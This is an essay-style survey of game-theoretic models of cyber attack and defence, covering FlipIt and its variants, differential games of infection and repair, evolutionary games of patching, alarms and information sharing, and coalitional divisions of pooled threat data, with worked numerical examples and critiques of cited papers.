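In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) study an attacker who sees every defensive move but needs time to break in again. They prove that moving at regular intervals is a best response for the defender if the attacker's waiting times after each reset are independent draws from one distribution. For example, if the attacker always strikes immediately after a reset and needs five days to succeed, two intervals of ten days between defensive moves leave the attacker in control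 for ten days in total, compared with 11 days for intervals of four and 16 days.

The cryptographic key example is more persuasive because computers can change keys without annoying anyone. Bowers and colleagues consider a company with 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. An attack that steals them all costs $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. The attacker therefore needs three months of access to break even. If the company changes its keys slightly more often than that, even an attacker who knows the schedule should quit. Each change costs $1 per key, so the company pays about $4 per key per year to avoid an annual loss of $200.

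This works because the documents are worth so little to the thief. A foreign intelligence service that valued each key at $40 a year would break even in nine days, and deterring it would cost about $40 per key per year. The model also assumes that a new key restores the defender's position completely, but it can't recover documents the thief has already copied. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend FlipIt for modelling attackers who want lasting control of a system, rather than those with a one-time mission.

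### What kind of game is FlipIt?

Collins and colleagues place FlipIt among stochastic games, which makes some sense because ownership is a state that determines what each side earns. But their table lists the original game as continuous in time, with neither player knowing the state or the history, while even partially observed stochastic games have rounds with a signal after each one. In basic FlipIt, every move succeeds, so the state doesn't change by chance either, and the only randomness is in the players' schedules.

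Van Dijk and colleagues compare their game with repeated games, where players face the same choices in every round, and conclude that it isn't one of these either. Bowers and colleagues suggest that it is related to games of timing, in which players choose when to act, and Zhang and colleagues call it "essentially a timing game".

"Timing game" seems to me a better name for FlipIt than "stochastic game". The players decide when to move, and the right mathematics concerns the gaps between moves. Someone who thinks of FlipIt as a stochastic game might try to solve Shapley's equation and find a best action for each state, which is no use to players who can't see the state.

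Which of the seven classes FlipIt belongs to depends on what the players can observe. If neither side learns anything during the game, each chooses only a rate, and the payoff formulas above define a normal form game with continuous actions. These formulas use averages, so the state no longer appears in them. If the defender commits to a rate and the attacker observes it, the game is a Stackelberg game. The history matters only when players react to what they discover during the game.

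*FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan, 2024) changes several of FlipIt's rules to turn it into an ordinary game with states. The new game is zero-sum and has a fixed number of rounds, and both players know the current state. Working backwards from the last round therefore gives a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. These changes make the game easier to solve, but takeovers are no longer secret.

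### When the defender has some evidence

Real defenders usually know more than those in FlipIt. Collins and colleagues recommend that models of advanced persistent threats use the information defenders have, such as imperfect alerts from intrusion detection systems. For example, a company that receives a convincing alert on Tuesday won't wait for a reinstallation scheduled for Friday.

This objection is stronger for some resources than for others. An attacker who reads messages with a stolen key may leave no trace, but one who signs forged messages with it risks discovery when a recipient questions a message. Van Dijk and colleagues propose a variant for the second case, in which the defender discovers a compromise with some probability, but they don't solve it.

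*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, describes an extension by Pham and Cid in which players can test whether they control the resource before deciding to move. In the equilibrium with move costs of 1 and 2, half of the defender's moves are unnecessary because the attacker hasn't moved since the defender's previous move. If the attacker kept to the same schedule, a reliable test would therefore be worthwhile at less than half the cost of a move.

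Laszka and colleagues extend FlipIt to several resources. The attacker may need to control just one of them, or all of them, as when a key is split between servers. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) combines FlipIt with a signalling game. Neither extension gives the defender ongoing evidence to weigh. Hammar's stopping game comes closer to answering the objection because the defender acts on alerts.

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds a different uncertainty, about who is helping the attacker. An insider, who may be malicious, careless or paid by the attacker, can steal or leak part of what the defender controls. The defender knows only the probability of each type of insider. Ownership stays hidden until a player moves, so the defender still has no evidence of a compromise.

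They found that a defender facing a malicious insider may do worse when the defender's moves cost less. Suppose the insider can steal up to 40% of the resource, and stealing is worthwhile only if the defender is in control more than 75% of the time. If the attacker's moves cost 1.9 times as much as the defender's, the insider steals nothing and the defender nets 0.47. If the attacker's moves cost four times as much, the defender is in control more than 75% of the time, so the insider steals and the defender nets only 0.35.

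Jiao and colleagues' solution for an insider of unknown type is less convincing, because the insider chooses one level of theft for all three types instead of a separate level for each. An insider paid by the attacker earns more from stealing than the stealing costs, so that type would always steal as much as possible, but in some of their equilibria the insider steals nothing.

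## Differential games, where attack and defence are continuous

In FlipIt, control passes from one side to the other in a single move. A differential game has no separate moves. Both players continuously adjust how hard they push, and a differential equation gives the speed at which the state changes:

x′ = f(x, a, d).

Here x is the state, x′ its rate of change, a the attacker's control and d the defender's. The state could be the position of a missile or the share of a company's machines that an attacker controls. Each player's payoff is their total gains minus losses over the whole game, sometimes plus an amount that depends on the final state.

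### Pursuit and evasion

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games in the 1950s to study problems such as a missile chasing an aircraft, and published a textbook on it in 1965. In the simplest chase, a pursuer runs at 8 metres per second and an evader at 6. The evader does best by running directly away and the pursuer by running straight at the evader, so the gap closes at 2 metres per second. If they start 100 metres apart, capture takes 50 seconds. Capture comes sooner if the evader alone turns aside and later if the pursuer alone does, so these strategies are a saddle point of this zero-sum game.

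In Isaacs's best-known problem, the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. The pedestrian can sometimes escape for ever by sidestepping. Isaacs therefore separated the game of kind, which determines who wins from each starting position, from the game of degree, which determines how well each side can do.

*The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020) studies a missile chasing an aircraft that has a defender. Earlier work had solved the game for starting positions from which the aircraft and its defender win. This paper solves the game of degree for positions from which the missile wins, and uses a counterexample to show that strategies previously proposed for it are not optimal.

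### The Isaacs equation

Computer security needs a different state. Let x be the fraction of machines that are compromised, with

x′ = a(1 − x) − dx.

The attacker compromises healthy machines at rate a and the defender repairs compromised ones at rate d, each at most 0.4 a day. The defender loses x a day, and each side loses 0.1 per unit of its own effort. In the zero-sum version, the defender minimises and the attacker maximises the total of x + 0.1d − 0.1a over time. A discount rate of 0.2 a day multiplies a loss t days from now by e^(−0.2t).

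Let V(x) be the defender's total loss from state x when both sides play optimally. Over a short time h, Shapley's equation for stochastic games would set V(x) equal to the loss during h plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Subtracting V(x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

0.2V(x) = min over d of max over a of [ x + 0.1d − 0.1a + V′(x)(a(1 − x) − dx) ].

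V′(x), the slope of V, is how much the defender's total loss rises for each unit of x. In the brackets, a is multiplied by (1 − x)V′(x) − 0.1, so the attacker should attack at full rate if this is positive and stop if it is negative. Similarly, the defender should repair at full rate if xV′(x) is above 0.1.

When both sides act at full rate, their effort costs cancel and the equation becomes

0.2V = x + V′(0.4 − 0.8x).

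The function V = x + 2 solves the equation, because both sides then equal 0.2x + 0.4. Its slope is 1, so attacking is worthwhile when x is below 0.9 and repairing when x is above 0.1.

| Fraction compromised | Attacker | Defender | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Full rate | Stops | Rises |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Full rate | Full rate | Moves towards 0.5 |
| Above 0.9 | Stops | Full rate | Falls |

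The distance between x and 0.5 halves about every 21 hours. Outside the middle range, V has a slightly different formula but stays within about 0.005 of x + 2. If effort cost 0.3 instead of 0.1, the thresholds would move to 0.3 and 0.7, but x would still settle at 0.5.

The equation assumes Isaacs' condition, which is that min-max and max-min give the same answer at each instant, so it makes no difference which side chooses first. The condition holds here because a and d appear in separate terms. It can fail if, for example, an attack works only on the part of the network that the defender isn't watching. Whoever chose second would then have an advantage, and the players would have to randomise, as in the alarm game.

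### Pontryagin's principle and fixed schedules

Solving for V at every state quickly becomes impossible. With one state variable for each of 20 machines and ten values for each variable, V would need 10²⁰ entries. Lev Pontryagin's principle follows a single path through the states instead. It uses the Hamiltonian, which in this game is the expression in square brackets with a co-state λ in place of V′:

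H = x + 0.1d − 0.1a + λ(a(1 − x) − dx).

At every moment on an optimal path, the defender's control minimises H and the attacker's maximises it. The co-state follows the equation λ′ = 0.2λ − ∂H/∂x. When both sides act at full rate, this becomes λ′ = λ − 1, and the only solution that stays bounded is λ = 1, the slope found above. Twenty machines would need only 40 equations, one for the state and one for the co-state of each machine. The difficulty is that the modeller knows the state at the start of the game but the co-state at the end, so the two sets of equations have to be solved together.

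An open-loop strategy is a schedule that fixes a player's actions as a function of time, while a feedback strategy makes them depend on the current state. Starting from a clean network, an open-loop defender would begin repairs after about 6.3 hours, when x is expected to reach 0.1, while a feedback defender would wait until x reaches 0.1. Both do the same thing against the expected attacker, but if the attacker arrives three days late, the open-loop defender spends most of that time repairing healthy machines.

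### Saddle points are not Nash equilibria in general

Collins and colleagues describe the solution of a differential game as a saddle point, a continuous version of the Nash equilibrium. This is correct only for zero-sum games. But in their example, several firms invest in finding vulnerabilities and choose how much of what they find to share through a trusted third party. Sharing damages a firm's reputation but helps the others. The firms aren't trying to minimise one another's payoffs, so the solution should be a Nash equilibrium, which lacks a saddle point's guarantee of a minimum payoff whatever the other players do.

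As in the Prisoners' Dilemma, such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose two firms add to a common stock of threat information, K, at rates s₁ and s₂, and the stock loses 30% of its value a day:

K′ = s₁ + s₂ − 0.3K.

Each firm gains K a day and pays s²/2 for sharing at rate s. With a discount rate of 0.2, a unit of information is worth 1/(0.2 + 0.3) = 2 to each firm, so each shares at rate 2. The firms would do best together if each shared at rate 4, because every unit helps both. In the long run, that would give each firm 18.7 a day instead of 11.3.

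Open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ in general-sum games. With feedback, a firm that shares more today must consider whether the larger stock will lead the other firm to share less tomorrow. The example avoids this problem because information is worth the same however large the stock is. In the game with compromised machines, the strategies in the table remain an equilibrium even if each side counts only its own effort.

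In other models, one side commits to a strategy first. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) describes a Stackelberg game of this kind, in which malware spreads through a network. It reports that about 100 of 1,000 nodes stayed infected when the attacker was stronger, but its solver kept oscillating, so the allocations it found may not be a solution.

### Malware that chooses when to kill

Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2011), in *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, modelled a worm on mobile devices that can destroy its hosts. A dead device harms the network but can't infect others. If S, I and D are the fractions of susceptible, infected and dead devices, their equations are, in simplified notation:

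- S′ = −βrIS − γpS
- I′ = βrIS − πγpI − kI
- D′ = kI

The network controls r, the rate at which devices accept messages, and p, the rate at which it distributes patches. The worm controls k, the rate at which it kills infected devices. The constants β and γ set the speeds of infection and patching, and π is the chance that a patch works on a device already infected. The game is zero-sum, and the damage includes infections, deaths, the bandwidth that patches use and the messages that devices refuse.

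Khouzani and colleagues proved that a saddle point exists and that the network's strategy at it is simple. Devices accept as few messages as possible until a certain time and then return to normal, while the network patches at full rate until another time and then stops. If patches can't heal infected devices and the worm's payoff depends only on the final number of dead devices, the worm first spreads without killing devices and then kills them at the maximum rate. In an example with fewer restrictions, the worm killed from the start, paused when devices began accepting more messages, and resumed once it had infected more of them.

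The schedule took about a second to compute. In simulations, damage rose by less than 9% when the devices' clocks were off by up to half the length of the game. The paper also reports a "220% to 270% reduction" in damage compared with the best fixed settings, which is impossible because a positive quantity can't fall by more than 100%. It probably means that the fixed settings led to between two and four times as much damage.

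The advice to stop patching depends partly on the game ending after four hours. Infections that remain at the end carry no further penalty in the model, so patching can't be worthwhile in the last few moments, however many devices are infected. The same would be true of the game with compromised machines if it had a fixed end. Starting from x = 0.5, both sides would stop about five hours before the end, with half the machines still compromised. The operator of a real network should add a penalty for infections that remain when the modelled period ends.

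### Good worms against bad ones

In 2003 the Welchia worm tried to remove another worm, Blaster, from infected computers. Lu, Xu and Yi (2016), in *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, studied this kind of contest. If y is the fraction of machines the defender holds, and each side chooses a power between 0 and 1, then

y′ = (defender's power − attacker's power) × y(1 − y).

The contest moves slowly when either side holds almost every machine, because a worm needs some machines to spread from and others to take. If y is the share of machines the defender holds, the defender loses 1 − y a day, plus k for each unit of power it uses. Against an attacker with constant power, Lu and colleagues find two thresholds where y(1 − y) = kz, where z is the discount rate. If kz = 1/8, the thresholds are about 0.15 and 0.85. They advise the defender to give up when y is below 0.15, fight at full power between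 the thresholds, and ease off above 0.85 until y falls back to that level. At exactly 0.15, the defender should match the attacker's power and hold that position.

The advice about the lower threshold is wrong. Suppose the attacker's power is 0.5, z is 0.2 and k is 0.625. If y starts at the lower threshold of 0.15, the defender's total cost is 5.83 for holding there forever, 5.14 for fighting up to 0.85 and holding there, and 4.78 for giving up. The defender should give up whenever y starts below about 0.23. Holding at 0.15 satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, but these are necessary for an optimum, not sufficient, so a modeller still has to compare the candidates' costs.

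Lu and colleagues also derive Nash equilibria for a game in which the attacker adjusts its power too. With kz = 1/8 for the defender and 1/6 for the attacker, a defender who starts with between 21% and 79% of the machines keeps exactly its starting share, while both sides fight at full power forever. They omit the proof because it resembles the one for a constant attacker, so these results need checking as well.

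The all-or-nothing strategies in these models come from assuming that cost rises in proportion to effort. Lu and colleagues also consider a defender who wants to reach a target share quickly. This defender should use full power if costs are proportional, but may do better with less if cost rises with the square of power. In the squared case, the best power against an attacker with power 0.25 is about 0.68 when a day at full power costs as much as eight days of delay.

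### Repairing machines after an APT

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Defending against the advanced persistent threat*, gave every machine its own equation. If Cᵢ is the probability that machine i is compromised, then

Cᵢ′ = (1/xᵢ)[aᵢ + β × the sum of Cⱼ over machines j with access to i](1 − Cᵢ) − yᵢCᵢ.

The defender spends xᵢ on protecting machine i and yᵢ on recovering it. The attacker's direct effort aᵢ is constant, so this is an optimal control problem with one decision-maker. Spending on recovery is again all or nothing, while spending on protection varies smoothly because it has diminishing returns.

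*Effective Repair Strategy Against Advanced Persistent Threat* (2019) lets the attacker choose too. Once an organisation has identified an intrusion, it has to divide its repair resources among machines that may be insecure. The method finds a "potential" Nash equilibrium, and the paper concludes that it is a real one after comparing it with many randomly generated strategies. Beating even thousands of random schedules is weak evidence, because a random schedule for dozens of machines is very unlikely to be good. A much harder test would be to fix the attacker's strategy and compute the defender's best response with a method like Li and colleagues', then fix the defender's strategy and compute the attacker's best response. *A differential game approach to patch injection* (2018) more cautiously calls its result a candidate for the Nash equilibrium.

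### Can machines be treated as a flow?

Collins and colleagues object that continuous time is unnatural in cybersecurity, where time is inherently discrete. The objection matters little when a network has many machines and each event affects only one of them. In the game with compromised machines, if attacks and repairs affect each machine independently, the average of x follows the equation exactly. In the long run, x then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N for N machines, which is 0.16 for ten machines and 0.025 for 400.

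Khouzani and colleagues tested their equations against simulations of individual devices. With 41 devices moving at random, the average of 20 runs closely matched the predicted damage, and the match improved with 123 devices. The match was acceptable for a cellular network of 400 devices. When the devices moved like people at a 2005 conference, who tend to meet the same people again, the infection stayed more local and did less damage than predicted.

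Smooth models track averages, so they miss what can happen when only a few machines are infected. Suppose each infected machine infects others at a rate of two a day, and the defender repairs each infected machine at a rate of one a day. In a smooth model, the infection is certain to grow. In a real network, an outbreak that starts with one machine has a 50% chance of dying out. A smooth model also can't represent a sudden change, such as the theft of an administrator's password. Li and colleagues' equations handle differences between machines better, but they treat infections of neighbouring machines as independent, even though a compromised machine makes its neighbours more likely to be compromised.

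### Do both sides see the state?

Feedback strategies require the players to know x, but as in stochastic games, it is doubtful that the defender does. Khouzani and colleagues avoid this problem by using schedules that depend only on time, but these still require estimates of how many devices were infected at the start and how fast the worm spreads. *Optimal Repair Strategy Against Advanced Persistent Threats Under Time-Varying Networks* (2023) instead has the defender respond in each period to the attacker's observed behaviour, which is optimistic because such an attacker's main skill is staying hidden.

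Hiding can be part of the game. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (2024) models an attacker who steers a vehicle off course while a detector tests for interference, but leaves saddle points in feedback strategies to later work. *A Supervisory Control Approach to Dynamic Cyber-Security* (2014) gives the defender imperfect information about which computers are compromised, and replaces the differential equation with a finite-state machine.

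In the game with compromised machines, observing x helps the defender little against a persistent attacker. A defender who always repairs at full rate loses at most x + 2 in total, which is never more than about 0.005 worse than the optimum. If there is no attacker, the same policy wastes 0.04 a day.

Knowing which machines are compromised would help the defender far more. The term dx describes a defender who reinstalls machines at random, so in a network of 1,000 machines a rate of 0.4 means 400 reinstallations a day, many of them on healthy machines. If the defender could aim all 400 at compromised machines, the equation would become x′ = 0.4(1 − x) − 0.4 = −0.4x while there were enough of them to repair. The defender could then remove the attacker from most of the network with the same effort that had left half of it compromised.

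## Evolutionary games, where populations adapt

An evolutionary game replaces each player with a large population. Each member uses a strategy without calculating which is best, and the strategies that earn more become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the main solution concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), in 1973. Maynard Smith (1974) used it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain how ritualised contests between animals could evolve.

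An ESS is a strategy that, once common, a small group playing something else can't displace. Let u(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against someone who plays y. Then x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, either

- u(x, x) > u(y, x), or
- u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The first condition is that newcomers do worse than everyone else against the common strategy. If they do equally well, the second condition is that newcomers do worse against one another than everyone else does against them.

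Manshaei and colleagues list software patching by users as a population game, and an invented example illustrates both conditions for an ESS. Users exchange files in random pairs. A user who patches loses 4, and an unpatched user loses 10 if the other user is also unpatched. If a share p of users patch, an unpatched user loses 10(1 − p) on average, which equals 4 when p = 0.6. Patching with probability 0.6 is an ESS. A few users who never patch do as well against the majority as users of the common strategy do, but they lose 10 when they meet one another, while a user of the common strategy would lose 6.4 on average against them.

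The replicator equation describes how a population gets there. The share xᵢ of players using strategy i changes at the rate

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff in the population).

For patching, this becomes p′ = p(1 − p)(6 − 10p), so the share of patched users, p, moves towards 60% from any mixed starting point.

In biology, the replicator equation describes reproduction. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that imitation can lead to the same equation, so it can also be applied to firms and attackers. Suppose each player occasionally looks at a random member of their own population and, if that member is earning more, copies that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The share of players using each strategy then follows the replicator equation, with the unit of time set by how often players look. This requires little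 of the players, but they must be able to see what others do and how well it pays. Because players only copy, a strategy nobody uses can never appear, so the equation can describe how an attack technique spreads but not how it is invented.

### The alarm game never settles

The alarm game needs two populations, because defenders only meet attackers. Let a be the share of defenders who raise the alarm and t the share of attackers who attack. The replicator equations are

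- a′ = a(1 − a)(5t − 1)
- t′ = t(1 − t)(5 − 6a).

Neither share changes at the Nash equilibrium, a = 5/6 and t = 1/5. From any other starting point where both populations use both options, the shares circle the equilibrium. When more than a fifth of attackers attack, more defenders start raising the alarm. Once more than five sixths of defenders do so, attacks decline. Alarms then become less common, and attacks increase again.

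The cycles close exactly because a⁵(1 − a)t(1 − t)⁴ stays constant. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) gives the general formula for this quantity in games with two options on each side. Small cycles take about 7.7 units of time, and the larger one in the table takes about 9.7.

| Point in the cycle | Alarm rate | Attack rate | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest alarms | 50% | 20% | 10% |
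| Most attacks | 83% | 57% | 10% |
| Most alarms | 98% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Fewest attacks | 83% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Average over the cycle | 83% | 20% | 3.3% |

Between the first two points, the chance of a breach reaches 18%. Over a full cycle, however, a and t average their Nash equilibrium values. The logarithm of a/(1 − a) grows at the rate 5t − 1 and returns to its starting value after each cycle, so t must average 1/5. The same argument gives an average of 5/6 for a.

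The odd result about penalties therefore still holds as a long-run average, even though nobody in the model calculates anything. Suppose both populations are at the equilibrium when a new law doubles the attacker's loss on detection from 1 to 2. Attacks first fall from 20% to about 9%. Defenders then relax, attacks climb to 36%, and the average stays at 20%. Anyone who evaluated the law at the low point would conclude that it had worked. Rauhut and Junker observed their participants for only 15 rounds after raising the punishment, which may have been too few to show a rebound.

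Closed cycles are a borderline case, however. Hofbauer notes that Maynard Smith's version of the dynamics, which divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff plus a constant, makes play converge to the equilibrium in constant-sum games, while other adjustments can make it spiral outwards. Play also settles if players compare themselves with two or more others before copying, or if those who revise their strategy choose a best response to the other side's current play. The model gives good reason to expect swings in attacks and vigilance, but whether they last depends on details of learning that nobody has measured for attackers.

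### Why mixed strategies aren't stable between attackers and defenders

Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that a game between players in different roles has no mixed evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Only a strict pure equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by switching to any other strategy, can be an ESS.

The proof is short and appears in teaching notes such as the University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)*. Suppose five sixths of defenders raise the alarm and a fifth of attackers attack. A few new defenders who never raise the alarm earn −1 on average, the same as the other defenders. In the patching game, such newcomers do badly when they meet one another, but here defenders never play against defenders. Selection therefore doesn't remove the newcomers, and the second condition for an ESS isn't met.

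The alarm game has no pure equilibrium, so it has no ESS. *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) reaches the same conclusion for every game with two roles and two options per role in which the best responses form a cycle. Selten's original paper, *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, shows that a mixed strategy can't be an ESS even when players have incomplete information about the other's role, provided the two roles always differ.

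Without an ESS, the modeller can still predict the cycles and their averages. Huttegger and Zollman (2010) argue more generally that testing whether an equilibrium survives a few newcomers gives only a partial account of how a population evolves.

### Checking the security models against the theorem

Collins and colleagues describe three uses of evolutionary games in security: deploying honeypots, taking control of a system as in FlipIt, and sharing threat information. They give the ESS as the solution concept for all three. Selten's theorem limits which strategies can be an ESS in the first two, where attackers face defenders.

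In the honeypot models, defenders choose whether to set up a honeypot, and attackers choose whether to attack. If honeypots are worth running only when attackers come, and attackers come only when honeypots are rare, the game has the same cycle as the alarm game and no ESS. *A three-party attack-defense deception game model based on evolutionary* adds a third population by treating deception, the intrusion detection system and the attacker as separate parties. It reports that deception lowers the attacker's profit and prolongs the network's survival. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that with several populations, too, only strict equilibria are stable under the replicator equation, so in any stable outcome of such a model, all members of a population must do the same thing.

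FlipIt is a more surprising case because its equilibrium with regular moves is pure. With move costs of 1 for the defender and 2 for the attacker, the defender moves every four days and the attacker every eight. The attacker nets 0 against that defender, and would also net 0 by moving every 20 days or never moving. The equilibrium isn't strict, so attackers can drift away from it and it isn't an ESS.

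The two populations may still reach the equilibrium. Suppose all the defenders share one rate and all the attackers another, and each population gradually shifts its rate in whichever direction increases its payoff. This is a two-population form of what Hofbauer and Sigmund call adaptive dynamics. Rates that start near the equilibrium then spiral into it. An evolutionary FlipIt model can thus have a stable outcome without an ESS, so a modeller needs to say which kind of stability the result has.

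Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, apply the replicator equation to populations of attackers, who may or may not attack, and defenders, who may or may not defend. They drew 100,000 games at random and looked for stable outcomes. The most common, at 39.8%, was that everyone defends and everyone attacks, followed by defence without attacks and then attacks without defence. They call the mixed equilibrium "potential internal stable", but the theorem rules out its being stable, and they found no game in which it was.

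None of their games cycles, which is odd for a contest of this kind. The cause is the payoffs. A defender who isn't breached receives a benefit only if they paid for protection, so an unprotected defender whom nobody attacks gets 0. The benefit always exceeds the cost, so protection is worthwhile even without attackers, and defenders never have a reason to drop it. If unprotected defenders also received the benefit when they weren't breached, every game in which protection deters attackers and is worth buying under attack would cycle like the alarm game.

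Bashir and colleagues' result on punishment depends on the same assumption. With an expected fine of 0.1, where the most valuable asset is worth 1, defence without attacks becomes the most common stable outcome, and they conclude that even a small chance of enforcement can matter a great deal. In the alarm game, a fine has no lasting effect because defenders respond to the drop in attacks by reducing their defences. Which model is more realistic depends on whether organisations cut security spending after years with few attacks.

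The model never produces the outcome in which nobody attacks or defends, because Bashir and colleagues assume from the start that both activities are worth their cost. Their condition for defence without attacks has a sign error. If v is the probability that a defence works, the cost of an attack must exceed the attacker's benefit times 1 − v, not 1 + v. The printed condition could never hold under their assumptions.

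### Defenders who copy one another

An ESS is most useful when all the players have the same role. Take the two firms that each decide whether to buy protection for 19, and turn them into a population of firms that meet in random pairs. If a share p buy protection, a protected firm's expected cost is 29 − 10p and an unprotected firm's is 28 − 8p. Protection is cheaper when p is above one half, and the replicator equation is

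p′ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

"All protect" and "none protect" are both evolutionarily stable. The third equilibrium, where each firm protects itself with probability 1/2, is not, because even a slight majority on either side grows. Nash equilibrium alone does not determine which outcome to expect, but in the evolutionary game the population moves to "all protect" if more than half the firms protect themselves at the start, and to "none protect" if fewer than half do.

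A regulator can also use this to work out how long to subsidise protection. Protected firms are better off only if the subsidy exceeds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of firms that are protected. The subsidy must be slightly more than 1 when no firm is protected, but it can shrink as firms copy one another and stop once half of them are protected.

Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing*, find the same pattern among firms deciding whether to join an exchange for information about attacks and fixes. A firm's own security investment is worth G. If two firms that meet both share, each gets SG, where S is greater than 1. Sharing has a cost x, partly from lost reputation, and the exchange charges a fee c. A firm that shares with one that doesn't bears both costs and gains nothing. If α is the share of firms that take part,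 then

α′ = α(1 − α)[α(S − 1)G − x − c].

Sharing spreads if α is above (x + c)/((S − 1)G) and dies out if α is below it. With G = 10, S = 1.5 and the costs x and c both equal to 1, the threshold is 40%.

Tosh and colleagues suggest that the exchange should pay firms to join at first and charge them later. In the example, a payment of more than 1 per firm outweighs the cost of sharing, so sharing spreads even if very few firms share at first. The later fee is risky because it raises the tipping point, to 80% for a fee of 3. An exchange that introduced this fee with 70% of firms taking part would lose them all.

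The model assumes that outsiders learn nothing from the firms that share. This is reasonable for a closed exchange, but warnings about attacks tend to leak, and some are useful only if they reach everyone. If a firm could get SG from a sharing partner without sharing anything, it would always do better to stay out, and "nobody shares" would be the only ESS. Tosh and colleagues also give every firm the same investment, so a bank's information is worth no more than a small shop's. Firms in their model can leave at any time, unlike those in a coalitional game, which can sign binding agreements.

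Random pairing is a strong assumption too, since most firms deal with the same partners every day. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models AI-assisted attack and defence in a well-mixed population and in one where players interact through a network. In the network, defenders form clusters that suppress attacks. The populations are finite, so chance also affects which strategies spread, and when payoffs have little influence on copying, all strategies are about equally common. The attacker's costs and benefits and the effectiveness of AI-assisted defence had the strongest influence on the long-run outcome, while the cost of defence mattered less. In the alarm game, by contrast, the average attack rate depends only on the defender's payoffs.

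### Do attackers imitate or plan?

Imitation seems a fair description of criminals who buy the same tools and read the same forums, but it fits an advanced persistent threat badly. A group that spends months on one target has few others to copy, and an attacker who behaves well on a first visit in order to strike on the second is planning ahead, which the replicator equation does not model. Even ordinary criminals may learn more about successes than failures. The equation assumes that they see both equally readily, but an attacker who gets caught is less likely to post about it. Attacks would then look more profitable than they are and persist at alarm rates that the equation predicts would end them.

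There is little data that could show whether attackers plan or imitate. Bashir and colleagues compare their model with a public dataset of attacks from 2014 to 2020, in which small organisations face more attacks than large ones and organisations with strong prevention suffer fewer successful attacks. Either kind of attacker would produce this pattern. Distinguishing between them would require a record of how particular attackers' methods, and the defences they faced, changed over time.

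Whether attackers calculate or imitate matters for a defender who relies on commitment. An attacker who calculates stops as soon as the alarm rate passes 5/6. Imitators stop gradually, as they learn that others do better by not attacking, and this is slow just above 5/6 because the difference in payoffs is small. If defenders hold the alarm rate at 85%, the share of attackers who attack takes about 32 units of time to fall from 20% to 1%. At 90%, it takes eight.

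## Coalitional games, where defenders join forces

When players can make binding agreements, the modeller replaces their individual moves with a characteristic function v. This function assigns every possible group of players S, called a coalition, a worth v(S), the total payoff its members can obtain by working together.

Suppose firms A, B and C are thinking of pooling their data on attacks. Each gains nothing alone. A and B together gain 60, A and C gain 40, and B and C gain 20. All three together gain 90, and the problem is how to divide it among them.

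### Stable divisions and fair ones

A division is in the core if no group could do better by leaving. If xᵢ is player i's share and N is the set of all players, the shares must add up to v(N), and for every group S

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summed over the members of S.

In the example, A and B must together get at least 60, A and C at least 40, and B and C at least 20. Many divisions meet these conditions, and A's share can be anything from 10 to 70.

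The Shapley value gives a single division of the coalition's payoff. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 20 | 0 |
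| **Average** | **40** | **30** | **20** |

With n players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: it pays out the whole gain, it pays equal contributors equally, it gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and its shares for two separate games add up to its shares for the two combined.

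The division 40, 30, 20 is in the core, because the three pairs get 70, 60 and 50. But *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* notes that the Shapley value often lies outside the core. Suppose A has the only sensor and needs one partner to analyse its data, so that AB, AC and ABC are each worth 60 and every other group is worth 0. The Shapley value is 40, 10, 10, but A and B could leave and share 60 instead of 50. The only division in the core gives everything to A, because if B or C received anything, A and the other could leave and share the full 60.

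*Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) gives convexity as a condition that rules out this conflict. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it, so the Shapley value is always in the core. The data-pooling game isn't convex, because B adds 60 to A but only 50 to A and C together, so the modeller has to check whether its Shapley value is in the core.

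In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In the core, no group of players would gain by leaving together. The Shapley value divides the payoff according to each player's contribution, whether or not anyone would leave.

### When no division is stable

Now suppose every pair gains 60 and all three firms together gain 72. For a split to be in the core, each pair must get at least 60, so the three pairs' shares must add up to at least 180. But each firm belongs to two pairs, so those shares add up to twice 72, or 144, and the core is empty.

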